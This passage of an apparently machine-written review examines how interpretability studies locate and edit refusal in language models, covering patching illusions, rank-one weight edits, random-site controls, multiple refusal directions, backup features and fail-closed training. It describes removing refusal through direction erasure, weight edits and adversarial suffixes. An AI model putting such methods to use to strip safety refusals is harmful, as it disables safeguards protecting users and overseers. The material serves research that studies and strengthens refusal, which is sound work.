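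$$h + \big(v \cdot (h' - h)\big)\,v = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)$$

and the output becomes $0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 5$.

| Copied from the run on 5 into the run on 1 | Hidden numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second numbers | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $v$ only | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
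| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The patch along $v$ has the same effect on the output as copying the third number, even though it leaves the third number unchanged. The two runs differ by 4 in the first number, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two numbers, adding 2 to each. Without the patch, the second number is zero on every input. Raising it to 2 adds 4 to the output.

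The first two numbers are like an MLP, and the third is like the residual stream that bypasses it. Copying just one direction of the MLP's state changes the answer completely, even though copying the whole state has no effect.

### A direction that fails the test and one that passes

Makelov and colleagues test for this in a real model by removing the disconnected part of a direction and patching along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. They also patch the whole component for comparison.

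Makelov and colleagues ran the test on GPT-2 Small, using the name-completion task described earlier, in which one of two names appears twice and the correct answer is the other. Earlier work had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the position of the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to select the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups but contributes almost nothing to the task. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They learnt one direction in that MLP's hidden layer and another in the residual stream just after layer 8.

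The table gives the average reduction in the logit gap between the right name and the wrong one. At 100% the two logits are equal, and a negative figure means the gap widened.

| Where the direction lies | Learnt direction | Without its disconnected part | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses 71% of its effect without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues trained another direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This reduced the gap even more than the original direction did, so the effect depends on where the MLP is in the network and hardly on what it has learnt.

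The residual-stream direction passes because whatever the first layers contribute at the last token has to go through the residual stream to reach the later heads. The signal those heads use must therefore already be there in an ordinary run, whereas an MLP can be inactive while the signal bypasses it. The researchers also checked where the direction gets its signal. Only the heads in layers 7 and 8 that carry the position of the repeated name had output along the direction that depended on the order of the names. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects the later heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

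This success depended on knowing the circuit beforehand. Every direction in the residual stream can be read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if three particular heads did not read it. A researcher studying refusal would first have to find the components that read the refusal signal.

Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem in any idle MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The signal is part of the MLP's input, so some hidden direction will track it. The MLP's output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, so some hidden direction can imitate the signal. The researchers' measurements support both steps, but they demonstrated the full effect in only two tasks, predicting names and recalling facts.

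### From a direction to a rank-one weight edit

Let $W$ be the MLP's output matrix and $x$ its hidden activation. Patching along $v$ from another activation $x'$ and making a rank-one edit $W + a\,b^\top$ change the MLP's output by

$$(v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,Wv \qquad \text{and} \qquad (b \cdot x)\,a$$

respectively. Each adds a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on how far $x$ points along one direction.

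The tiny network shows how an edit can use a disconnected part. Changing its output weights from $(0, 2, 1)$ to $(4, 2, 1)$ makes it output 5 on input 1, as the patch did. The edit gives a nonzero weight to a number that previously had a weight of zero. Ablating that number would not have changed the original network's output, but the edited network's output depends on it.

Makelov and colleagues prove that for any patch along one direction of an MLP's hidden layer, some rank-one edit makes exactly the same change at the patched token. Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent and affects every token. But in tests on 40 pairs of facts in GPT2-XL, the edits changed the answers about as often as the patches did.

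The link in the other direction is approximate. Makelov and colleagues took ROME edits and looked for a vector $v$ such that subtracting $(v \cdot x)\,v$ from the hidden activation would do nearly the same thing. The best choice has the form

$$v = \alpha\, W^{+} a + u, \qquad Wu = 0$$

where $W^{+}$, the pseudoinverse, finds hidden activity that produces a given output. The first term makes the MLP write the new answer. The second, $u$, has no effect on the output, so the researchers could adjust it freely to make $v$ respond to the right subject. In layers 20 to 35 the two interventions closely matched in their success, the hidden direction they responded to and how much they disturbed the MLP's output overall. Without $u$, the intervention almost completely failed, with rewrite scores below 0.001.

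An edit like ROME only needs a layer whose hidden activations distinguish the subject and whose MLP output affects later layers. Many layers can meet both conditions without storing the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed at almost every layer.

Makelov and colleagues do not regard this as a fault in the edit, since editing is meant to change the model. But the edit's success does not show that the layer stored the fact. Their experiments also do not show that the edited layers store nothing, because an edit could work the same way in a layer that does hold the fact. The close match is limited to layers after layer 15, where the causal traces peak in this model. Makelov and colleagues measured only the probability of the new answer and the overall disturbance, so they do not know whether related facts changed as they should.

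### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly argue that a good direction can also fail the test.

They return to the tiny network, where the third number carries the signal. Its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is the sum of $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which does not affect the output, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along the second vector alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test makes a genuine direction look like an illusion.

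The same calculation for the suspect direction $v$ leaves 40% of the effect, so in this network the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales each part to length 1. In this network, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, because the output depends on only one direction and both remainders point along it. The test then cannot tell the two directions apart. Wu and colleagues, who point out the rescaling, believe it makes the loss worse, which is not the case here.

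This is a good reason not to define an illusion by the test, but it applies less to the result in GPT-2. The MLP there has 768 output dimensions, so what remains of a direction does not have to lie on a single line. The evidence from the whole-MLP patch and the random weights also doesn't depend on the test. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the tiny network, rotating the coordinates makes the suspect direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that a real model's division into attention heads and MLPs gives better grounds for preferring one description.

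Wu and colleagues also point out that the 46.7% reduction in the logit gap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. That seems too dismissive, because the model favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on a typical sentence, and after a reduction of that size it would still favour it by between six and seven to one. When several components share a signal, one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

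Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may only produce one particular answer. This is less of a problem for weight edits, because ROME also fits each edit to one fact.

Wu and colleagues would regard solid examples of the effect as evidence of "latent causal structure" in the model, not as illusions. That may be a better name for something an intervention can activate. But a latent structure may play no part in the unedited model's refusals, so a researcher who wants to learn how the model refuses still needs to know whether the unedited model uses it.

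### Directions trained to have a large effect

Distributed alignment search often finds a direction that changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, trace most of this excess to the training objective. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the activations in the two runs and $g$ is the gradient of the score, then to a first approximation

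$$\text{whole activation: } g \cdot \Delta \qquad\qquad \text{direction } d \text{ of length 1: } (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole activation, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole only if the others' combined effect is in the opposite direction. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $g = (1, 1)$, copying the whole activation changes the score by 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $g$ changes it by 1.207, and the remaining direction changes it by −0.207. With $g = (0, 1)$, copying the whole activation has no effect, but the halfway direction still changes the score by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues describe this second case, in which the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant.

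An objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will favour such halfway directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in the residual stream of six small language models and compared their effects with those of copying the whole activation at the same layer and token. The learnt direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. The median was 4% of the change produced by replacing the entire input, but one in ten was above 43%.

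When the researchers changed the objective to match the effect of the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. The difference between the average activations of two classes, a direction that requires no such training, also had an effect close to that of the whole activation.

These results qualify the advice from Makelov and colleagues to look for directions in the residual stream. The stream is a complete bottleneck only across all tokens in a layer, or at the last token after the last layer. At a single earlier token, it is not, because information can reach the output through other tokens. Much of the excess at the 4,300 sites came from changes in attention, since holding attention fixed removed 75% of the total effect.

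In GPT-2, patching the direction that passed the test also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% versus 123.6%). This does not make the direction false, because the comparison measures effect size, not whether the direction represents the right thing. The comparison can also miss a dormant pathway. In the tiny network, patching along $v$ has exactly the same effect as copying all three numbers, and it looks suspicious only when compared with copying just the first two.

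### What to check in a refusal edit

None of the experiments above tested an edit that removes refusal. Tanyel and Ayvaz used base models and did not test ablation or weight edits, so applying their results to refusal is an inference. The inference is reasonable for edits optimized to end refusal, because the objective rewards any change that has that effect.

The most useful check on such an edit to an MLP is to compare its effect with that of patching in the MLP's complete activation from a matched harmless request. If the model still refuses after the patch but complies after the edit, the edit probably does something that the MLP does not do in ordinary runs. For a rank-one edit $W + a\,b^\top$, a researcher can also measure the unedited MLP's output along $a$. If it is the same for requests the model refuses and those it answers, the edit has added a signal instead of removing one.

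Deleting weights can cause the same problem if two parts of a layer normally cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to the refusal score and another subtracts 5. Deleting the first part lowers the score by 5, even though the layer as a whole contributes nothing. Ablating the entire layer would show that it contributes nothing, because the score would not change.

Erasing a direction can also mislead, although *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of ablation from the patching that Makelov and colleagues studied. In the tiny network, erasing $v$ from $(1, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$ and an output of 0, the same output as removing the third number. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* therefore adds two checks, that the erased directions vary on ordinary inputs and that erasing random directions with similar variation does no comparable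 damage. The first check would not catch $v$, because its disconnected half varies with the input. One also has to check that the part read by later layers varies.

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues erased is less exposed to this problem because it is a difference between two averages. If activity along some direction is the same on every request, it is the same in both averages, and the subtraction cancels it. The refusal direction therefore cannot contain a component that is dormant on the requests used to calculate it, which rules out the simplest form of the problem but not every form.

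In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network in which adding a difference of averages to an activation can work through a hidden unit that outputs zero on every natural input. The network assigns inputs to class A when a score is positive. The silent unit computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$ and outputs zero if the result is negative. Adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, which by itself changes the answer to A. On the other class B example, the same intervention works through a unit that is normally active for class A. Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request could likewise cause a refusal by an unusual route. Checking whether it activates neurons that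 are silent on real refusals would help detect this.

The closest evidence on refusal itself comes from steering, which adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared a direction computed as a difference of averages with two trained directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosines between the directions were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%, and the connections found for one direction reproduced most of the effect of another. Holding attention fixed reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% across three models, so refusal steering does not seem to rely on the changes in attention that Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

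This makes it less likely that each trained direction opened its own dormant pathway. It does not show that the unedited model refuses through the shared pathway, because Cheng and colleagues compared steered runs only with one another. Testing that would require tracing the same connections in ordinary refusals and comparing them with those in the steered runs.

A weight edit at a site needs its own test, even if patching shows that a signal normally passes through that site. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can give opposite results. The effect of a patch depends on how a site's activity differs between two inputs, while the effect of an ablation depends on how active the site is on one input. In the paper's example, patching any one of several sites reverses the decision, but ablating one moves the score only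 half the distance needed to reverse the decision.

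## Testing whether other places work as well

A site where a weight edit stops a model from refusing is special only if edits at other sites do worse. Researchers often check this by repeating the edit at random sites, where it usually fails. But an edit designed for one site can fail at another where a different edit would succeed. What researchers can conclude from the check therefore depends on how they chose the edits for the random sites.

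### Why each site needs its own best edit

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two sites, A and B, has more control over refusal. The activation at each site is a pair of numbers. At each site, the researcher finds the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and moves the activation one unit along it, toward the harmless side.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that separates the requests | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
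| Gradient of the refusal score | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Fall in score from one unit along the separating direction | 2 | 0 |
| Fall in score from the best one-unit change | 2 | 3 |

The researcher's edit suggests that B has no influence on refusal, but the best edit at B has a larger effect on refusal than the best edit at A. If the researcher had picked A because its activations separate the requests well, the comparison would be nearly circular, since the same property would have determined both the choice of site and the success of the edit.

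*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which describes a way to shift a model's default language toward Hindi or Spanish, compares its selected neurons with random sets of the same size. It applies one edit rule to both and treats the rule's failure on the random sets as proof that the selected neurons are necessary. That failure shows only that this rule does not work on random neurons.

### Truthfulness at sixteen heads and at one

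Wang and Veitch ran the fairer comparison on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish truthful from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

Their first edit used an existing method. For each selected head, they computed the average difference between its activations on truthful and false answers, and added a multiple of it to the head's output. They multiplied each reply's truthfulness score by its informativeness score, so the model could not do well by saying nothing. Editing the selected heads gave higher scores than editing random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), where the edit often had no noticeable effect.

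Wang and Veitch suspected that the recipe favoured the selected heads, because the activations used to choose the heads also determined the edit. A head with an inaccurate probe would get a noisy edit. They therefore used preference training to find the best edit for each set of heads, with truthful answers as the preferred responses. If $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer and $S$ is the chosen set, the edit adds

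$$(a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h$$

to the residual stream. $W_h$ is the matrix that writes head $h$'s output, $b_h$ is the vector that the edit adds at that head, and $a$ determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input.

With these optimized edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as tuning every head in the model. But the random heads often did just as well, even though the first edit had failed at those same heads. Wang and Veitch then optimized a separate edit for each of 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of these heads matched the result of tuning the full model, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

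If those 24 heads are representative, about a fifth of the model's heads, or roughly 210, would work equally well. The sample is small, so the true number could be anywhere from about 95 to 415. A random set of 16 heads would include at least one such head about 98% of the time, which also explains why the larger random sets worked.

Wang and Veitch restrict $b$ to the chosen heads but leave $a$ free, so the strength of an edit at one head can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. Some random heads may have succeeded because their edits drew on the outputs of other heads. Also restricting $a$ would be a stricter test, and it might reduce the number of other heads that work as well as the selected ones. It would not repair the original evidence, because the selected heads did no better than random ones even with $a$ unrestricted.

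The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, without the model writing a reply. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, but do not consider the result rigorous evidence.

### How far this applies to refusal

The logic of this comparison applies to any behaviour, but the number of random sites that work as well has to be measured for each one, and it could differ between refusal and truthfulness.

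Refusal might have even more places where an edit works equally well, because an edit only has to disrupt it, whereas Wang and Veitch's edits had to make a behaviour more common. But it might also have fewer. A general shift toward caution might raise scores on questions about misconceptions, and many heads may be able to produce that shift. Editing an arbitrary head may be less likely to make a model comply with requests about fraud, violence and computer intrusion without damaging its other abilities.

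Existing studies of refusal do not settle whether other places work as well. Orgad and colleagues found two nearly separate sets of weights whose deletion reduced refusal to a similar degree, and Kazemi and colleagues found several neurons that could each bypass it. Both results show that refusal can be controlled from more than one site, but the researchers had searched for these sites. In such studies, random weights or neurons usually had no effect. They received the same treatment as the located ones, such as deletion or silencing, so they resemble the random heads in Wang and Veitch's first experiment.

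In research on editing facts, random sites sometimes work less well than selected ones. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) presents a method that edits facts in selected neurons, and the edits were less successful when the neurons were random. In the same study, ROME performed only slightly worse without localization. The choice of site probably matters more when an edit can change less at each site, so a random-site control is especially worth running for very small edits.

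### A rank test for a located site

A simple statistical test can make this comparison. Suppose a researcher has located one attention head and draws 20 others at random. The researcher trains the best edit for each of the 21 heads, using the same edit size, data, effort and limit on damage to other abilities. (Equal effort may require different settings. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times as high for a single head as for all the heads together.) The researcher then ranks the heads by how much their edits reduce refusal on new requests.

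If the located head is no different from a random one, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places, so the probability that it comes first by chance is 1/21, or about 0.048. More generally, if $k$ of $n$ random sites do at least as well as the located one, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

With 20 random heads, one tie raises $p$ to 0.095 and three raise it to 0.19, so a result with several ties no longer supports the claim that the site is special. In Wang and Veitch's experiment with single heads, a located head that also matched full tuning would have had a $p$ of at least 6/25, or 0.24. The researcher should decide beforehand how close two results must be to count as a tie, and should not try several located heads and report only the best.

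If a site outperforms a random sample of others, that shows it is better than a typical site, but not that it is unique. Even if 14% of all heads worked as well as the located head, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. So in a model with 1,024 heads, more than 100 others could work as well as a head that ranks first among 21. A researcher would have to test about 300 random heads without finding a match to be similarly confident that fewer than 1% work as well.

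The result also depends on where the random circuits come from. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) took four circuits that earlier researchers had found in language models and tested whether removing each one did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size in at least 90% of cases. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. But the circuit for completing Python documentation failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and could overlap with it. To test whether other places work as well, the random circuits should come from the rest of the model, since an overlapping one might succeed because of the part it shares. They should also come from similar layers.

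A model may still use a located site that fails the rank test. In a controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately identified parameters where the researchers had inserted information, but knowing this location did not predict which intervention would work better. Similarly, a refusal mechanism could be at one site while edits elsewhere override it. Boglioni and colleagues point out that treating the sites selected by one attribution method as the true ones would not solve this problem, because a second method would then score well merely by agreeing with the first.

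### Twelve neurons and their 4,096 subsets

A located group that beats random groups may still contain parts it does not need. Shi and colleagues studied a circuit that makes GPT-2 complete a range of years with a later year, and found that about half its connections could be removed without making the circuit less faithful to the model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined this by selecting groups of 12 MLP neurons and testing all 4,096 subsets of each.

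Each question required a model to combine two facts. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and the answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of the 12 neurons with those from a run on a simpler question, which asked for the main character's name. The answer counted as changed if the first token of "Simba" became more likely than the first token of "Scar".

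| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the 12 selected neurons changed the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions where 12 random neurons did | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that changed it | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each changed it | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

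The last row counts only the questions where the full group changed the answer. In most of these cases, across the three models, the 12 neurons could be split into separate parts that were each enough to change the answer. So "these 12 neurons change the answer" describes one intervention that works, but interventions on fewer or different neurons would work too.

Two separate subsets are not necessarily two mechanisms, though. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 1 when replaced. If the preference starts at 5, any six neurons are enough to reverse it, so the group contains two separate sets of six. If it starts at 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and a group of 12 is too small to contain two separate sets of eight. The neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the starting preference differs.

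Yavuz's results fit this explanation. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 less confident answers but only 4 of the 13 more confident ones. Yavuz chose the dividing line between the two groups after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory. Similarly, two edits at different sites may each stop a weak refusal but not a firm one, so anyone who claims that several sites are interchangeable should report how firmly the model refused before the edits.

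### A group that passes the random control but carries no relevant content

In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced this preference on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

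When Yavuz gave these neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions, the model's preference barely changed, even though by the usual standards the neurons look like part of the mechanism for recalling capitals. Their activity was nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation between questions of only 0.12. The answer depended on this signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about Paris or any other particular capital.

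Studies of refusal that set neurons to zero would benefit from a content-matched control, which replaces activations with values from similar inputs. While the model processes a harmful request, a researcher could give the selected neurons the values they take on a matched harmless request, then the values they take on a different harmful one. If the neurons signal harm, the first change should weaken refusal and the second should not. If setting them to zero ends refusal but neither replacement does, they probably supply a constant input that refusal depends on. If both replacements end refusal, the change may just be disrupting the model in general.

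The two-fact questions show why the second replacement is needed. When Yavuz gave the selected neurons values from an unrelated question, the preference for the right answer still fell by 85% to 92%, depending on the model. Much of the original effect therefore came from disturbing the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba", which only the matched values were meant to do.

### Different circuits and backup components

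Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue that a task generally has no unique circuit. They searched GPT-2 for small sets of connections that could complete sentences with the right name while every other connection was set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but both completed every sentence correctly. Twenty such searches produced sets that used 7,382 connections in total and had only 11 in common.

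They regard this overlap as negligible, but each set contained about 3% of the roughly 32,500 available connections, so 20 unrelated sets would have had practically none in common. With only those 11 connections, the model completed more than 90% of the sentences correctly, and with only three of them it completed 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, so the model usually preferred the wrong name.

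So the circuits differed greatly but shared an important core. Chen and colleagues did find accurate circuits without the three connections, but only after splitting the task into two sentence types by the order of the names. This is evidence against the idea that any single connection is indispensable. It is weaker evidence for their claim that the alternative circuits all operate in the normal model, because they tested each one with the rest of the model switched off.

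A backup component starts working only when another part fails. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, report backups for refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders to identify features whose removal made the models comply with harmful requests. Many of these features, including 77 of the 110 found in Llama, were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter.

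When the researchers removed both active and inactive features, Llama complied with about 600 of 861 requests. When they removed only the active ones, it complied with 372. In Gemma, the number fell from about 280 to 103. Removing a feature that stays inactive should have no effect, and the researchers conclude that the inactive features switch on and support refusal once the others are gone. Some of them may instead be inactive on the prompt but normally become active while the model writes its reply.

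A backup can hide the importance of the site it replaces. The backup may also look unimportant when a researcher removes it alone, even though refusal would depend on it once other parts of the model were damaged.

### Refusal directions at right angles to one another

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the view that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradient descent to search Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for directions that would cause refusals when added and, when erased, would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

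They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone consists of every direction of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are at right angles to one another and the coefficients are not all zero. Cones of up to five dimensions existed in every model they tested, although the least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew.

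A cone can exist even if the model uses only one signal. Suppose activity along $b_1$ and $b_2$ is 5 each, and the model refuses when the sum exceeds 6. Erasing either direction lowers the sum from 10 to 5, which ends refusal, and erasing the direction halfway between them lowers it to 0. Every direction between $b_1$ and $b_2$ works, so these directions form a two-dimensional cone, even though the model uses only the sum. If the same total were spread equally over three directions, erasing one would leave 6.7, and the model would still refuse. This may be why high-dimensional cones contain weak directions.

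Wollschläger and colleagues note that perpendicular directions can still affect each other, since erasing one made the other weaker in later layers. They therefore looked for directions that control refusal but barely affect each other's strength in any layer, and found several. Each was less effective than the last, but all did much better than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together worked better than erasing the difference-of-averages direction that Arditi and colleagues had used. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as confirmation that refusal has several distinct mechanisms.

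That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because two signals can be independent without the model processing them separately. In the example above, erasing $b_1$ leaves activity along $b_2$ at exactly 5, so neither direction affects the other, and erasing both does more than erasing one. Yet a single sum determines whether the model refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that they trained all the directions on the same target replies, which may have limited their ability to find distinct mechanisms. They had produced the compliant targets by erasing the difference-of-averages direction, so the search rewarded other directions for reproducing its effect.

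They also tested whether text alone could affect one of the independent directions, since we would learn little about normal refusals from a direction that no input can affect. They trained adversarial suffixes to weaken it, and the suffixes made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as erasing the direction did. This makes it less likely that the direction is purely artificial. However, they also trained the suffixes to produce compliant replies, so weakening the direction may not have caused the model to comply.

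### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests, such as those that lack necessary information or ask for something the model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly at right angles.

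Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations made it refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests. The wording of the refusals varied with the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single shared control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in how they make it refuse.

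When nearly every request leads to a refusal, differences between directions are hard to see, so these figures are weaker evidence for a single control than they appear. The direction for incomplete requests also had almost no effect on Qwen-7B. But an analysis with sparse autoencoders, available for the Gemma and Llama models, supports the single-control interpretation. The different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, and each also had its own features related to its style or subject.

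Erasing directions gave a different picture. The table shows the percentage of refused harmful requests that each model no longer refused afterwards.

| Direction erased | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| One direction computed from all 11 kinds of request | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

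In Gemma, erasing any single category's direction removed at most 14% of refusals, but erasing a direction computed from all the categories together removed 81%. We would expect this if each category's direction captures only part of a signal they all share. For example, if every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.5, erasing one would remove only about 55% of the activity along their average. The exact percentages warrant some caution because erasing Gemma's general safety direction removed only 1.8% of refusals in this test, while Joad and colleagues report that it largely eliminated safety-related refusals in another.

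### Training a model to have several routes

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that erasing one direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in four standard chat models. If these models had several independent ways to refuse, removing one should usually have left refusal intact. Coalson and Hong compare such a model to a safety system that unlocks when one part fails, and propose a training method meant to keep the model refusing after such a failure.

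Their method finds a direction whose removal ends refusal, then trains the model to refuse while that direction is erased. It repeats this for ten rounds, each time erasing every direction found so far. In Llama-3-8B, erasing all ten directions after training raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In another version, trained with only the most recent direction erased in each round, erasing all ten raised the share to 97%. That version had also learnt several directions that could cause refusals, but they did not work as backups for one another.

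Across five models and six kinds of prompt attack, the full method lowered the attacks' average success rate from 28% to 1.6%. Different attacks weakened different directions, and no attack suppressed all of them. After the training, some models also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Llama-2-7B answered 72% of these requests before the training and 46% after it.

Only the first five of the ten directions were active on harmful requests, while activity along the others was close to zero. When added to harmless requests, just three of the ten made the model refuse more than 90% of them. The result therefore does not show that the model has ten separate routes to refusal. If the model still refuses with all ten erased, something outside them must be sustaining refusal. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model mechanisms that no linear direction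 captures. The training rewarded the model for refusing without these ten directions. The 1% figure shows that it learnt to do so, but does not rule out that another direction could end refusal.

### Several mechanisms or several ways into one

An ordinary model could have more than one direction that controls refusal because it has several refusal mechanisms, or because researchers can reach the same mechanism at several points. Erasing and adding the signals help to distinguish these possibilities:

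| How two signals affect refusal | Erase one on a harmful request | Add one on a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Either signal is enough | Still refuses | Refuses |
| Refusal requires both | Complies | Complies |
| The signals add up toward a threshold | Complies if the rest falls short | Refuses if the addition is large enough |

Wollschläger and colleagues selected directions that end refusal when erased and cause it when added. Signals that add up explain this combination better than either of the other arrangements does. If each direction belonged to a separate mechanism that could produce refusals alone, the others would still produce them after one was erased. The same reasoning applies to the models that Coalson and Hong tested before special training. In these ordinary models, refusal more plausibly depends on one decision that researchers can influence in several ways, though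 the signals that feed it may have different sources.

Some evidence does not fit this picture. The silent features that Prakash and colleagues found suggest that refusal has some backups. Llama-2 70B with its system prompt still resisted most attacks after Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction. Joad and colleagues found that some refusals of unanswerable or incomplete requests remained after they erased the safety direction, so these kinds of refusal depend partly on other signals.

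A model can also stop refusing because something blocks the refusal signal later in the network. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that adding a direction for a compliant character lowered a Llama model's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction in early layers did not bring refusals back, but adding it in later layers partly did. The compliant character therefore seems to act after the model has computed the refusal signal. An edit at a different site that strengthened this character would stop refusals without removing what normally produces them.

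Measuring a continuous refusal score would distinguish the possibilities better than counting refusals. A researcher could erase two signals separately and then together. If their effects add up, erasing both should lower the score by about the sum of the individual drops. If one signal is a backup for the other, erasing both should lower it by much more than that sum. If refusal requires both, erasing either one should already remove most of the score, and erasing the second should add little.

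## Testing whether the located part can restore refusal

Most of the experiments so far remove refusal. Some also induce it, usually by adding a direction to a chat model that can already refuse. A harder test is to add only the located part to a model that does not refuse, then check whether it refuses harmful requests.

### Why breaking refusal is easier than building it

Imagine a model in which refusal takes three parts. A detector responds to harmful requests, a link carries its signal to the position where the reply begins, and a writer turns the signal into refusal words. Let $x$ be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the detector, the link and the writer. The refusal score is

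$$s = a\,b\,c\,x$$

and the model refuses when $s$ is above 5. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $c = 5$, a harmful request scores 10 and a harmless one scores 0.

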